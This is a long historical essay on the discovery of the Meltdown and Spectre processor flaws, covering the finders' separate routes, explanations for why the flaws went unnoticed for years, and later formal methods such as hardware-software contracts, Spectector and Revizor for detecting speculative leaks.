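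In his retrospective on cyber.wtf, Fogh writes that he made the link to speculative execution in December 2016 or January 2017, while preparing a talk about Covert Shotgun. G DATA's *Inside Meltdown and Spectre* (2018), an interview with him, also gives January. At first he planned only a version of Hund's attack that would use speculative execution to find the kernel's location. In March, while in the audience at a conference talk, he got what he calls a Spectre-style attack to work on code he had added to a small hypervisor, but he did not publish it.

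Later that month Fogh visited Graz and tried to interest Gruss and Michael Schwarz in the idea, because he doubted he would have time to pursue it alone. All three were very sceptical and decided to finish their existing projects first. Fogh returned to the idea in July, when an injury to his climbing partner gave him more free evenings.

Fogh (2017) described the outcome in *Negative Result* on 28 July. His program was close to the later Meltdown attack. It had the forbidden load, a second load whose address depended on the first load's result, and a timed read at the end. To delay the forbidden load's retirement, he put 300 additions before it, each of which needed the previous one's result. He tested the program on one processor, an Intel i3-5005U of the Broadwell generation.

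1. With the value 0 at the kernel address, the second load should have brought a known line into the cache. Reading that line took 71 cycles on average, against 286 when Fogh removed the second load. The processor had therefore continued past a forbidden read, and the later work had left a trace.
2. With the value 4,096, the second load should have fetched a line 4,096 bytes further on. It fetched the same line as before, as if the value were still 0.
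3. Fogh then inserted an instruction that added 4,096 to whatever the forbidden load had returned. This time the result did show up in the cache, so transient instructions could calculate with a value and leak the answer.

Fogh concluded that Intel's chips process the forbidden read but replace the value with zero. The German company Cyberus Technology disproved this for Broadwell a few months later by reading kernel memory on a Broadwell machine. Fogh may have seen the zeros that a Meltdown attempt often returns when it loses the race against the exception, and mistaken them for the processor's normal behaviour. He himself blames the failure on oversimplifying the experiment.

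Fogh also reported what had worked. Under the heading "Pandoras box", he wrote that speculation continues after a violation of the kernel's isolation and that the discarded results of speculation can leak. He thought an attacker could probably use the branch target buffer to influence what a processor runs speculatively, which is the basis of Spectre variant 2. His post gave readers four of the five parts in one program, and he told them plainly which one was missing.

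### Jann Horn and Intel's manuals

By then Horn had reported Spectre. He was 22 and worked in Zurich for Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws. According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), Horn began reading Intel's manuals in late April 2017 to make sure the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. He learned from them that data fetched after a wrong guess stays in the processor's cache. He realised that his code might leak secrets this way, and then that other code might too.

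Horn knew of the Graz group's timing research. He discussed his idea with Felix Wilhelm, who also worked at Google in Zurich and had applied the branch-collision attack to hypervisors. Horn saw that an attacker could use the same collisions in reverse, to redirect the victim, and he credits Wilhelm's work with the basic idea for variant 2.

Horn reported both variants to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June, about five weeks after he had started on the manuals. The report did not mention Meltdown. Horn and his colleagues had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly, but like Fogh and the Graz researchers in March, they thought it unlikely. He later tested the idea and reported Meltdown to the vendors before Fogh's post appeared, so he and Fogh worked on it independently.

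Most of the people involved were nevertheless in contact that spring. On 5 May, Horn wrote to Gruss on a Linux mailing list, copying Lipp, Schwarz and Fogh, to ask about the way KAISER, the Graz group's new kernel defence, switched page tables. Nothing in the message suggests that any of them knew the patch would also stop Meltdown.

### Paul Kocher and fault attacks

Kocher had sold his company, Cryptography Research, to the chip-technology firm Rambus, and had time for research again after he left. He told Scientific American, in *Meltdown and Spectre Expose the Dark Side of Superfast Computers*, that he began by asking where designers had accepted complexity and given up security to gain speed. In slides from 2019, Kocher and colleagues credit Mike Hamburg, a cryptographer at Rambus, with a narrower question: "Are there any security implications from speculative execution?"

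Kocher's answer came from his experience with fault attacks, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's clock or power supply so that a correct program makes a mistake, then works out a secret from the result. A speculating processor makes mistakes of this kind by itself. It discards the results, but Kocher knew many side channels that could reveal them. He therefore treated the wrong path as a faulty run of the victim's program and asked what an attacker could learn from it.

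Kocher had working attacks before he learned that anyone else was involved. McLellan (2018), reporting on one of Kocher's talks in *Paul Kocher*, says that Kocher was the paper's only author until he told the processor and operating-system companies, which had heard similar things from others. In an oral history recorded with Yost in 2023, Kocher again says that he and Horn worked independently.

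### Cyberus, Graz and the origin of KAISER

Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer and a co-founder of Cyberus, had read about Fogh's idea. According to the Taipei Times (2018), he and some friends tried to make sense of Fogh's post over beer and burgers one evening in Dresden in late November 2017. Prescher went home and by 2 a.m. had written code that supported the idea. He and his co-founder Werner Haas developed an attack that read kernel memory, then reported the attack to Intel.

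The Graz group built the defence against Meltdown before they knew of the attack. Gruss (2017), in *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*, offered it to Linux developers on 4 May 2017 as a defence against attacks that reveal the kernel's location. He wrote that many researchers now considered the randomisation of that location dead. He did not claim that KAISER would also stop programs from reading the kernel's data, because he did not yet know that programs could do this.

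Busvine (2018), in *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw*, reports that Gruss, Lipp and Schwarz were working from their homes on a weekend in early December when Gruss's program printed the addresses of websites he had visited in Firefox. Until then they had thought such an attack possible only in theory. They spent hours looking for an error, then contacted Intel and learned that others had already found the flaw. In mid-December they joined Kocher's group and Cyberus to write the two papers.

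### Publication and who had read whom

The vendors had been preparing fixes in confidence since June. Horn said in January 2018 that he had heard nothing from Intel for months until early December, though a Google spokesman told Davies that the two sides were in regular contact. The embargo ended on 3 January, seven months after Horn's report. It ended a week earlier than planned because the technology site The Register had reported the flaw.

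| Finder | Starting point | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogh | Attacks on the kernel's location, including his own | A trace from instructions after a forbidden read, but no kernel data | Published 28 July 2017 |
| Horn | Intel's manuals, then Wilhelm's work on branch collisions | Spectre variants 1 and 2, later Meltdown | Spectre reported 1 June, Meltdown before 28 July |
| Kocher | Fault attacks and Hamburg's question | Spectre | Some months after Horn |
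| Cyberus | Fogh's post | Meltdown | From late November |
| Graz | Attacks on the kernel's location, and talks with Fogh | Meltdown | Early December |

The finders' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, credits three teams with discovering Meltdown independently. The teams built their attacks separately, but Prescher was testing Fogh's idea, which Fogh had also proposed to the Graz group in March. *Spectre and Meltdown*, the conference slides by Horn, Kocher and colleagues, credits Fogh with "contributing ideas" to Meltdown. There were therefore two routes to Meltdown, Horn's and Fogh's, rather than three.

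That Horn and Kocher both discovered Spectre is the more surprising coincidence. Kocher does not trace his work to the attacks that find the kernel's location in memory, and Horn's account of variant 1 begins with a manual. Neither seems to have needed a result from 2016 to think of variant 1. The recent completion of earlier research therefore can't by itself explain the timing of variant 1, although it is a reasonable explanation for Meltdown and variant 2.

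### Three ways to measure the delay

The delay can end on 1 June 2017, when Horn reported Spectre, but where it starts depends on what one thinks a discoverer needed.

| Starting point | Reason for starting there | Delay to June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro, November 1995 | Intel's mass-market processors began to speculate past branches and run instructions out of order | About 21½ years |
| Cache attacks, 2005 | Published, practical methods could reveal which cache lines a program had used | About 12 years |
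| First kernel-layout attacks and Flush+Reload, 2013–2014 | Researchers had a precise way to read the cache and evidence that refused reads leave traces | 3 to 4 years |

The longest figure measures exposure, the years in which someone with a fast Intel processor might have found the flaw by experiment, whether or not anyone had reason to look. An attacker who found it and kept it secret could have used it for all of that time.

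The shortest figure fits the route Fogh took in his research. He regards the cache attacks from around 2005 as the foundation and Hund's 2013 paper as the start of the line of work that led to Meltdown. By this measure, the field moved fairly quickly. The interval is even shorter for variant 2, because Horn built on branch-collision research from the previous year.

But the attacks also work with Prime+Probe, which was public by the end of 2005, and architects knew by then how processors handle a wrong guess. So for variant 1, the best estimate of the delay is twelve years, during which someone who had read the open literature could have put the parts together. McLellan quoted Kocher in early 2018 as giving a similar figure, saying that the flaws should have come to light 15 years earlier.

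### Whether the attack could have run in 1995

The figure of 21½ years assumes that the attack would have worked on a Pentium Pro. The attacker would have needed a clock, a way to empty the cache, and enough time on the wrong path to start two loads.

The clock was available. The Pentium Pro kept the original Pentium's cycle counter, and programs could normally read it without special permission.

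Emptying the cache would have taken longer than it does now. Intel did not offer clflush until the Pentium 4, so the attacker would have had to push data out by reading other data, as the VAX engineers had described in 1990 and as the Chrome script did in 2017. The first Pentium Pros had an outer cache of 256 kilobytes with 32-byte lines. Replacing all of it would mean reading 8,192 lines from main memory, which would take about 0.8 milliseconds at 100 nanoseconds per line, so an attacker could make roughly a thousand attempts per second. If each bit took ten attempts to read reliably, the attack would read about 12 bytes per second, or a 1,024-bit number in about ten seconds.

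The processor spent much less time on the wrong path than a recent chip does, but probably long enough for the attack. At 200 MHz, this time was some 20 cycles, or more if memory was slower in 1995. The processor would have to fetch the secret from the inner cache, shift it to form an address, and issue the second load, which should take fewer than ten cycles. The second load does not have to finish before the processor detects the misprediction. These few operations also fit easily into a 40-entry reorder buffer. But the buffer would limit the distance between the bounds check and the array reads to fewer than 40 operations, compared with 188 instructions in Kocher's test, so less existing software would contain a usable pattern.

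The warning about implicit caching in Intel's manual, which covered the Pentium Pro, supports part of this estimate. Only a test on the chip could show whether it passed forbidden values on to later instructions, as Meltdown requires.

Finding code to attack would also have been harder. Horn's variant 1 attack on the kernel relied on eBPF, which Linux has had only since version 3.18, released in December 2014. Browsers in 1995 did not compile scripts from websites into fast machine code. Someone with a Pentium Pro could probably have written a program to show that the processor runs past a bounds check in that program. But to steal data from another program or the kernel, they would have had to find suitable code already in it.

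### What people tested on old processors

The *Meltdown and Spectre* site states that Meltdown "potentially" affects effectively every Intel processor since 1995, except Itanium and Atom chips from before 2013. It bases the 1995 date on the fact that all these chips run instructions out of order, and says the researchers had successfully tested Meltdown on generations going back to 2011. Busvine's article for Reuters dropped the qualification and said the flaw affected most Intel processors made since 1995. Cyberus was more careful in its own account, which said the company had tried Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Broadwell chips and named Intel designs since 2010 in particular.

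Some 16 years of processors separate the Pentium Pro from the oldest chips in these tests. In February 2018 a Linux user asked about his five Pentium II and III machines, on which a Spectre test had read nothing useful. The kernel developer Alan Cox replied that the Pentium II does speculate, but that as far as he knew nobody had fully evaluated chips of that age. He added that a successful test is fairly easy to recognise, but that proving a processor safe is much harder. The user did not explain how his program cleared the cache without the clflush instruction, which these chips lack. A program that fails to clear the cache will find nothing even on a vulnerable chip.

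Software labels can't replace a test either. The same discussion began when tedheadster (2018) reported that Linux 4.15 listed his i486 as vulnerable to all three variants. He thought this unlikely, and according to Cox, only later x86 chips used speculation. A post on the hobbyist forum VOGONS relays a test in which the Spectre program worked on Intel chips from Sandy Bridge to Skylake but crashed on an older Core Quad. The crash doesn't show that the Core Quad is safe, because the program may have used an instruction that the chip lacks.

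The most thorough tests on old machines were on Apple computers with PowerPC processors. TenFourFox's *Actual field testing of Spectre on various Power Macs* (2018) used an adaptation of the published program, compiled in 20 versions for different processors and at different optimisation levels. The program did not recover a single byte from either a 600 MHz G3 or a 450 MHz G4 of the 7400 type. The tester had expected both to be difficult to attack because of unusual limits on how they speculate through indirect branches. He concluded only that they withstood this particular program.

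Results on later PowerPC chips were mixed and inconclusive. According to a summary by the Japanese site applech2 (2018), the program succeeded on a mid-2000s iBook G4 with a 7447A processor but failed on a PowerBook with the closely related 7447B.

The three measures are not equally well supported. Tests by the Meltdown researchers establish that Intel hardware was open to Meltdown for about six years before 2017. A hobbyist's test of an iBook, reported second-hand, suggests that at least one consumer machine was open to Spectre around the time of the 2005 cache attacks. The standard program recovered nothing from the G3 and the early G4, although both speculate, so the existence of speculation in 1995 does not prove that the attack worked then. The case for the Pentium Pro rests on Intel's manual and estimates of timing. Someone with a working machine could check it, but Cox thought the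 return on finding definitive answers for such old processors was "close to nil".

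## Why architects and security researchers did not combine the parts

Before 2017, computer architects understood how processors handle wrong guesses, and security researchers understood how to read a cache by timing. People from both groups have since tried to explain why nobody combined this knowledge sooner. Some of their explanations account for the flaw better than for the delay in finding it, and others cover only the last year or two of that delay.

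### What architects assumed about discarded work

John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke on a keynote panel about the attacks at the 2018 Hot Chips conference. He had just shared the Turing Award for his work on processor design. *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 2* (McLellan, 2018) quotes him admitting that "lots of us missed this problem for about 10-15 years". The Next Platform (2018) reports that he said 15 to 20 years.

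The panel's main explanation was the definition of correctness that IBM introduced in 1964, which leaves out timing. Paul Turner, a Google engineer who worked on the countermeasures, described the resulting belief that nobody could observe the work a processor did on a wrong guess, because the processor discarded it. Hill and colleagues, the panel's speakers and chair, call this the incorrect assumption that speculation is a "black box".

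If they are right, designers should have taken great care that discarded instructions never produced a wrong value, but little interest in their other effects. Smith and Pleszkun's 1988 paper fits this well, since it shows how to undo stores to the cache but does not mention the lines that cancelled loads bring in. Companies that shared the definition should also have made similar mistakes independently. Hill and colleagues list processors from Intel, IBM, Apple, and Arm and its licensees as vulnerable to some form of Meltdown.

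When a Hot Chips audience member proposed the principle of "no access without authorization", Hill answered that the original architects thought they were already following it (McLellan, 2018, *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 3*). The architects counted a load that raised an exception before it retired as a refused access, which was correct under the 1964 definition.

Engineers still thought about timing despite this definition. Digital's engineers described the cache channel in 1990, while working on the VAX security kernel. Later in the decade, after cancelling the kernel, Digital released the Alpha 21264, which ran instructions speculatively and out of order. The company had therefore employed people who understood each half of Spectre.

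Digital made both its processors and its operating systems, so it also fits poorly with an explanation that Jon Masters gave at Hot Chips. He said that hardware and software engineers had stopped talking to each other after companies that built whole systems gave way to separate hardware and software companies. Each side designed its own part and discussed it with the other afterwards, if at all. Many programmers had never heard of speculation, and its performance gains were so impressive that few people examined how it worked. His account is a fair description of the PC industry.

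### The demand for speed

The security writer Bruce Schneier told Communications of the ACM that the flaws show what happens when designers put performance before everything else (*When Performance Is Pursued Above All*, 2018). Kocher agrees, saying that processor designers "were looking at performance and not looking at security" (*Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Daily Herald).

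Hennessy blamed the buyers as well. Bill Gates once complained to him that customers compared word processors by counting features on a checklist instead of asking which one worked best. Hennessy said that speed is the first item on the list for processors. Masters recalled a period when performance grew by 52 percent a year and customers came to expect it. Researchers had similar incentives. Hill and colleagues write that the committees that choose conference papers often valued performance, and that architecture conferences accepted too few papers describing attacks.

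These remarks could mean that designers knew of a danger and accepted it, or that they never considered it. Hennessy's account supports the second reading. He said that until a year earlier nobody would have given up performance for more security, but added, "we never asked that question until now". Some readers of Schneier's blog claim that hardware engineers knew about such weaknesses and kept quiet, or that Intel's managers knew, but they offer no documents. Fogh guesses that Intel was taken by surprise.

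Demand for speed explains why architects had little reason to look for leaks, but not why the search succeeded in 2017, because buyers had wanted fast processors all along. An interest in speed could even lead someone to an attack. In *Some thoughts on Spectre and Meltdown* (2018), Percival describes how he found his. In late 2004, after submitting his doctoral thesis, he was reading Intel's optimisation manual for pleasure. He read that a common way of arranging memory made two programs on a hyperthreaded processor slow each other down. He reasoned that if one program could slow another by accident, the second could measure the slowdown to learn what the first was doing. Within a few weeks he had stolen an RSA key. Horn also started from Intel's manuals, which many other engineers had read for advice on performance.

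### Side channels as someone else's subject

Until 2018, according to Hill and colleagues, many architects considered side channels "at most a modest concern for the private sector". The history of the subject made this easy to believe. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Side Channels* begins with the billions of dollars that NATO governments spent, from the 1960s, on shielding equipment whose stray signals might give away secrets. After the Cold War, people started to realise that usually nobody had been listening. In the late 1990s, Kocher and his colleagues showed that measuring a chip's power consumption could reveal its cryptographic keys. All the smartcards then on sale were vulnerable, which delayed their use in banking and elsewhere by two to three years.

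The smartcard episode shows that commercial chip makers could take side channels seriously when an attack threatened their product. But an attacker can hold a smartcard and attach instruments to it, and that threat must have seemed remote to someone designing a server processor. The fields were still divided in March 2018, when Hill introduced his slides on the attacks, in CRA's *A Primer on the Meltdown & Spectre Hardware Security Design Flaws* (2018), by saying that he was "a computer architect, not a security expert".

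### AMD and the order of the permission check

AMD is a good test of these explanations. It used the same definition of correctness as Intel and sold to the same customers, yet its processors do not pass forbidden kernel data to later instructions in the way Meltdown requires. According to Hill and colleagues, a processor can prevent the attack by making a load that depends on an earlier load wait until the earlier one has passed its permission check.

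Whether AMD adopted this order for security is not publicly established. Hill and colleagues explain how a design can avoid Meltdown but do not discuss AMD's reasons. On 3 January 2018 AMD issued a statement that, as the Daily Herald summarises it, put its products at little or no risk but did not explain the design choice. AMD's designers might have foreseen that discarded instructions could leak data, followed a general rule of always checking permission before handing out data, or found that the early check suited the rest of their design.

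AMD's designers probably did not foresee the leak, because AMD's processors were open to Spectre. When the attacks became public, AMD said its chips were not vulnerable, and Kocher corrected this in a talk that McLellan attended. By Kocher's figures, AMD's branch predictor used only the lowest 12 bits of a branch's address, compared with 22 on Intel's chips, so unrelated branches could more easily share a prediction on AMD's. Designers worried about leaks from wrong guesses would have had good reason to separate one program's predictions from another's. Had AMD known that its main rival's processors leaked kernel memory, it would also have had a commercial reason to say so. General caution or convenience therefore seems a more likely explanation than foresight, but the evidence does not show which.

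AMD sold fast processors that checked permission first, which is evidence against the idea that competition forced Intel to accept Meltdown. The two companies' chips differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the check slows a processor. But Intel announced at Hot Chips in 2018 that its next server processor, Cascade Lake, would resist Meltdown without help from software, so it evidently found any slowdown acceptable.

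The comparison better supports the 1964 definition as an explanation. Both designs were correct under that definition, so both would have passed a test of whether a chip followed its instruction set. Such a test would have given Intel no failure to investigate and AMD no better result to advertise.

### Closed hardware and easier targets

Security researchers were not bound by the architects' definition, and their job is to find what designers overlook. Schneier finds the researchers' delay more surprising than the designers' mistake. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier, 2018), he writes that the designers lacked the expertise to find the flaws, and that the people who had it were too busy with ordinary software vulnerabilities.

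Fogh explains in the interview *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* that processors are harder to study than software. A researcher can see what a program does by putting it through a disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, but can study a processor only by guessing how it works and writing programs to test the guess. He doubts that anybody understands everything that happens inside a modern processor, which may have 5 billion transistors. Software also had many security holes, and around 2000 there was a running joke that anyone who found a certain kind of text-handling operation in a program had found a way to attack it.

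The research also paid poorly. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh says that most companies paid about $1,000 for a reported flaw, and researchers had no guarantee of finding one. That left the research to universities, hobbyists and firms whose clients paid for security testing.

If this explanation is right, the discoverers should be people whose income did not depend on the result, and they were. Fogh worked in the evenings, Kocher had left his job, Prescher wrote his program at home after a night out, and the Graz group were academics. Horn had a salary from Project Zero, which Google founded only in 2014. Fogh thinks more people began to look beyond software because it had become harder to attack and the security industry had grown.

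The secrecy of processor designs seems to have mattered less than the lack of attention. Chips were no more open after January 2018 than before, yet researchers soon found more attacks. Hill and colleagues' table of related attacks had twelve entries by October, up from the original three, and Schneier reported seven more attacks in November. Researchers could evidently work with closed hardware once they knew what to look for.

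Poor pay is also an incomplete explanation, because universities had been paying people to attack processors since 2005. According to Percival, over the following years they attacked the inner caches for data and instructions, the outer cache, the store of address translations and the branch predictor. These researchers missed Spectre even though they had the time and skill to study processors.

### Leaks as faults in cryptographic code

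A better explanation for this group is how researchers understood a leak. Google researcher Daniel Moghimi writes on the blog of SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, that people mostly saw cache timing as an isolated problem. The solution was to change how programmers wrote cryptographic software. Percival's history is consistent with this. He says that over twelve years people became reasonably good at writing programs that did not leak.

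The best-known side-channel attacks from 2005 to 2012 targeted implementations of RSA and AES, which compute with a secret key. Researchers who took these attacks as their model would look for other programs that use secret keys, and would judge whether a program was vulnerable by the instructions in it. The remedy, constant-time code, then made the problem look solved for each library that adopted it. Researchers could work on these attacks without asking what a program with no key might do when the processor speculatively executes a path the program never actually takes.

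The kernel-layout attacks that began in 2013 did not involve cryptographic code, and within about four years that line of work had led to Meltdown. So researchers made fast progress once they studied the processor's own behaviour. However, this is only one case, and by then they also had Flush+Reload, a more precise tool.

### Disbelief

Several people who thought of the attack put it aside because they assumed it could not work. In 2016 Gruss told Fogh that chip makers would have found such a glaring hole in testing and would never have sold the chips. Schwarz recalls telling Fogh that Intel would not have made so big a blunder. Fogh did not expect to succeed either, but says he continued in large part because a friend, the security researcher Halvar Flake, encouraged him.

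Gruss reasoned sensibly but overestimated testing. Moghimi points out that many components later involved in attacks on Intel processors were "entirely fine from a validation perspective". Tests before production usually cover only some of a chip's components and do not run real workloads. A test that compares results with the instruction set also cannot detect a leftover cache line.

The Graz group changed its mind in the autumn of 2017, after noticing that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting a great deal of work into KAISER, sometimes without saying why. Amazon had found that one patch made certain operations take about 400 percent longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to install it. Gruss thought this made no sense for a defence that only hid the kernel's location. The group concluded that a much more serious attack must exist. They tested for it one Sunday afternoon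 in early December and got it to work.

The speed of that success suggests that the group had lacked the conviction to try, not the skill. Ex-Intel engineers were just as surprised. Prescher's first thought when his program worked was "It can't be true". Percival says the most common reaction to Meltdown he heard from security people was to ask what on earth Intel's processors were doing.

Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) argues that the attack was not obvious, since some very clever people got close that summer and failed. This is persuasive for Meltdown. But disbelief can only delay people who already have the idea, and the Graz group first heard it from Fogh in 2016. Disbelief therefore explains about a year of the delay for Meltdown and none of the delay for variant 1, which Horn reported about five weeks after he began reading the manuals.

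### A less valuable target before the cloud

Changes in how people use computers make the delay less puzzling. Hennessy told the Hot Chips audience that much more personal information is now online, and that strangers, even adversaries, share cloud servers. Hill and colleagues add that computers routinely run code downloaded from strangers.

In the 1970s many users shared one machine, and users of TENEX and Multics exploited or demonstrated leaks in both systems. By 1995 most computers with Intel processors were personal computers. A malicious program on a PC could usually open the PC owner's files directly, so it gained little from reading them slowly through the cache. The attack became more valuable as Amazon began renting virtual machines to the public in 2006 and Google released Chrome, which compiled scripts from websites into fast machine code, in 2008.

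This explains the first ten years after the Pentium Pro well, because an attacker would have had few good targets then. It explains only a small part of the twelve years after 2005, since both changes had happened by 2008. Academics also did not always wait for a valuable target. Both Percival and Acıiçmez's team published attacks that few people could have carried out at the time.

### The number of combinations

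Hindsight also makes the search for insecure combinations look smaller than it was. In *Oral History Interview with Paul Kocher* (Yost, 2023), Kocher said that caches and speculative execution were each well understood but were insecure in combination. He added that doubling the number of components in a system makes the number of pairs about four times as large. The number of triples becomes about eight times as large.

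Spectre variant 1 needs three features: speculation, a cache that keeps the lines from discarded loads, and a clock. The table shows how many combinations a researcher would face with feature lists of different lengths. The lengths are illustrative, since there is no agreed list of a processor's features.

| Features on the list | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
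| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

With 50 features, a researcher who spent one working day on each combination, at 250 days a year, would need about five years for the pairs and 78 years for the triples. Most combinations would be harmless, and a day might not be enough to notice a harmful one. Kocher warned Yost of a similar distortion in accounts of his own career, in which people see the ideas that worked but not the many bad ones he started on and dropped.

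The number of possible combinations explains why nobody could have checked them all, but it does less to explain why researchers missed this one. Caches, speculation and branch prediction are the main techniques behind every fast processor. A researcher who began with the five features that matter most for speed would have had only ten pairs and ten triples to consider. The attacks Percival lists used several of those features, one at a time. Researchers were studying what each component revealed about a program, which did not lead them to examine components together.

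### What intelligence agencies may have known

These explanations cover only published discoveries, and an intelligence agency could have found the attacks earlier and kept them secret. In *Spectre/Meltdown & What It Means for Future Design 1*, McLellan writes that nobody noticed the weakness for 15 to 20 years, but adds "maybe the NSA and equivalents, who knows?" Schneier told Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the NSA or any other country had exploited the weakness.

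Techdirt's *NSA Denies Prior Knowledge Of Meltdown, Spectre Exploits* quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, as saying that the NSA did not know about the flaw and had not exploited it. He also said that the government would never put a major company like Intel at risk by keeping a vulnerability open. His denial is weak evidence, because an agency that had exploited the flaw would also have reason to deny it.

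The evidence on the other side is also weak. People in the NSA programme that paid for Sibert's 1995 study knew that cache timing could form a covert channel, but the study doesn't mention discarded instructions. Kocher told Yost that when he started out, the people who could write code, knew some hardware and followed cryptography could be counted on one hand, "outside of government anyway". His remark leaves room for such experts inside government but doesn't show that they found anything. The attacks only read memory, and an attacker could have used them without leaving obvious damage, so the lack of known victims proves little.

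### People who knew both fields

Most architects did not know security, and most security researchers did not know hardware. This is the most common explanation, but it does not account for the few people who knew both. Ruby Lee, Percival and Kocher were among them, and none of the three published Spectre in the decade after 2005. Lee co-wrote the 2006 paper on Itanium's speculation as a covert channel, and in 2018 she gave a keynote at MICRO, a leading conference on processor design. Percival read processor manuals for fun and attacked cryptographic software. Kocher had listed cache hits as a source of timing leaks in 1996 and went on to design security hardware.

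Their work suggests that knowing about the parts was not enough to combine them without asking the right question. Lee's channel needed a sender that already had the secret, and Percival's spy process observed memory accesses that the victim was supposed to make. Both treated leaks as coming from what a program really did, so architects were not alone in assuming that discarded work doesn't matter. Kocher's experience with fault attacks gave him a reason to examine execution on the wrong path.

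Kocher's case also supports the incentives explanation. He had the relevant knowledge for most of the period, but his company's clients paid for other work, such as protecting pay television. He told Yost that he earned far more from this work than from his work on SSL, the protocol that protects web traffic, though he thinks the SSL work was much more useful to society. He found Spectre soon after he had time to choose his own problems.

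Because so few people could have made the connection, chance may have played a large part. Suppose each of them had a 1 percent chance per year of finding variant 1. The chance that they would all miss it for twelve years would be about 55 percent with five people and about 0.2 percent with fifty. The 1 percent is invented, but the comparison shows that a small field could miss the attack for a long time by chance alone.

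The same arithmetic makes the double discovery of 2017 less surprising. Among five people, two or more would find the attack in the same year about once in a thousand years. Among fifty, it would happen about once in eleven years. The number of qualified people grew. Kocher estimated in 2023 that perhaps 500 people attended Real World Crypto, a conference on problems of this kind. Not all of them would think to examine the work a processor discards, but the discovery no longer depended on one of a handful of specialists having a free year.

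## Whether systematic search finds such flaws sooner

Researchers have known since January 2018 that the work a processor discards can leak data. If earlier researchers missed such flaws only because they had no reason to look, new ones should have been found before the vulnerable hardware went on sale, or soon afterwards. Researchers also began to specify what a processor is allowed to leak, so that a computer could search for violations.

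### Writing down what may leak

In 2018 slides, Mark Hill called IBM's definition of correctness, which excludes timing, "Architecture 1.0" and suggested that the field needed an "Architecture 2.0" that also covers leaks. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed a precise form for such a specification in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020).

A hardware-software contract is a rule for working out everything an attacker may learn when a processor runs a given program on given data. It fixes what each instruction reveals, such as the address of a load. It also fixes whether only the instructions in the program's official sequence count, or those on wrongly predicted paths as well. For a program p that starts with data σ, the rule produces a list of permitted observations, C(p, σ). Let H(p, σ) be what an attacker can measure on the hardware, such as which lines are in the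 cache. The processor satisfies the contract if the following holds for every program p and every pair of starting states σ and σ′:

If C(p, σ) = C(p, σ′), then H(p, σ) = H(p, σ′).

So if two runs look the same under the contract, an attacker with a stopwatch must not be able to tell them apart either. Guarnieri and his co-authors built their main contracts by combining two choices:

| What an attacker may learn | Instructions that count | What this means |
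|---|---|---|
| Addresses of jumps, loads and stores | The official sequence only | Constant-time code is safe. Spectre violates this contract. |
| Addresses of jumps, loads and stores | Wrongly predicted paths too | Programmers must keep secrets out of addresses on wrong paths. |
| Addresses and loaded values | The official sequence only | Data that the processor loads only on a wrong path stays secret. |
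| Addresses and loaded values | Wrongly predicted paths too | Nothing the processor loads is secret. |

A contract that permits less leakage shifts more of the burden from the programmer to the chip. Guarnieri and colleagues proved, using a model of a simple out-of-order processor, that several proposed hardware defences satisfy the contract in the third row. On such a chip, a browser running untrusted scripts would need only ordinary bounds checks. Cryptographic code would still need extra protection, because this contract does not cover a key that the program has loaded during normal, non-speculative execution.

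### Comparing runs with and without speculation

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, had already used a similar comparison to define when a program is safe from Spectre. Their property, speculative non-interference, requires that speculation reveal nothing that the program would not have revealed anyway. Let N(p, σ) be the addresses of the program's jumps and memory accesses without speculation, and S(p, σ) the same list with speculation. The program is safe if this holds for every σ and σ′ that agree on all public data:

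If N(p, σ) = N(p, σ′), then S(p, σ) = S(p, σ′).

The earlier example of Spectre variant 1 fails this test. The attacker supplies x = 4000, and the secret byte at address 5000 is 9 in one run and 10 in the other. Without speculation, the bounds check fails both times and the program reads neither array, so the two runs look alike. With speculation, both runs load address 5000, but then the first loads address 104,608 and the second loads 105,120.

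The cache attacks of 2005 do not violate the property, because it applies only when the victim's table lookups are the same for every key without speculation, and in those attacks they already differ.

Spectector, the tool that accompanied the definition, tries to prove the property for all inputs at once. It represents unknown data with symbols, as in algebra, and uses an automatic solver to check whether any two runs could break the rule. It needs no model of a chip's predictor, because it assumes that every branch goes the wrong way, for up to 200 instructions in the published experiments. The researchers tested it on 240 small programs, which they made by compiling 15 vulnerable pieces of code by Kocher in different ways. It found every leak Kocher had pointed out, some subtler ones, and barriers that compilers had inserted unnecessarily.

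Microsoft's compiler looked for known patterns of vulnerable code. *SoK* (Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of software defences, reports that it missed similar code that was just as vulnerable. Spectector produces proofs instead, but they cover only the kinds of speculation in its model, as *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) makes explicit. If a real chip also speculates in other ways, a program that passed the check may still leak.

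### How Revizor tests a finished chip

Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Revizor*, described a tool that looks for such surprises in commercial processors. Fogh's automated search of 2016 had no written standard of what should stay secret, whereas Revizor tests a chip against a contract. It repeats these steps until it finds a violation or runs out of time:

1. It generates a short random program. The branches only go forward, so the program can't loop forever, and all memory accesses stay within one or two 4-kilobyte pages.
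2. It generates random starting values for the registers and memory. It limits their variety so that some inputs will look identical under the contract.
3. It runs the program on an emulator, a software imitation of the processor, which records what the contract permits an attacker to see.
4. It runs the program on the real chip with one input after another and uses a method such as Prime+Probe to record which parts of the innermost cache changed. The earlier inputs train the chip's predictors for the later ones.
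5. It compares inputs that looked identical in step 3. If they left different traces in the cache, the chip may have violated the contract.
6. It swaps the two inputs' positions in the sequence and measures again, in case the difference came from the predictors' training and not from the data.

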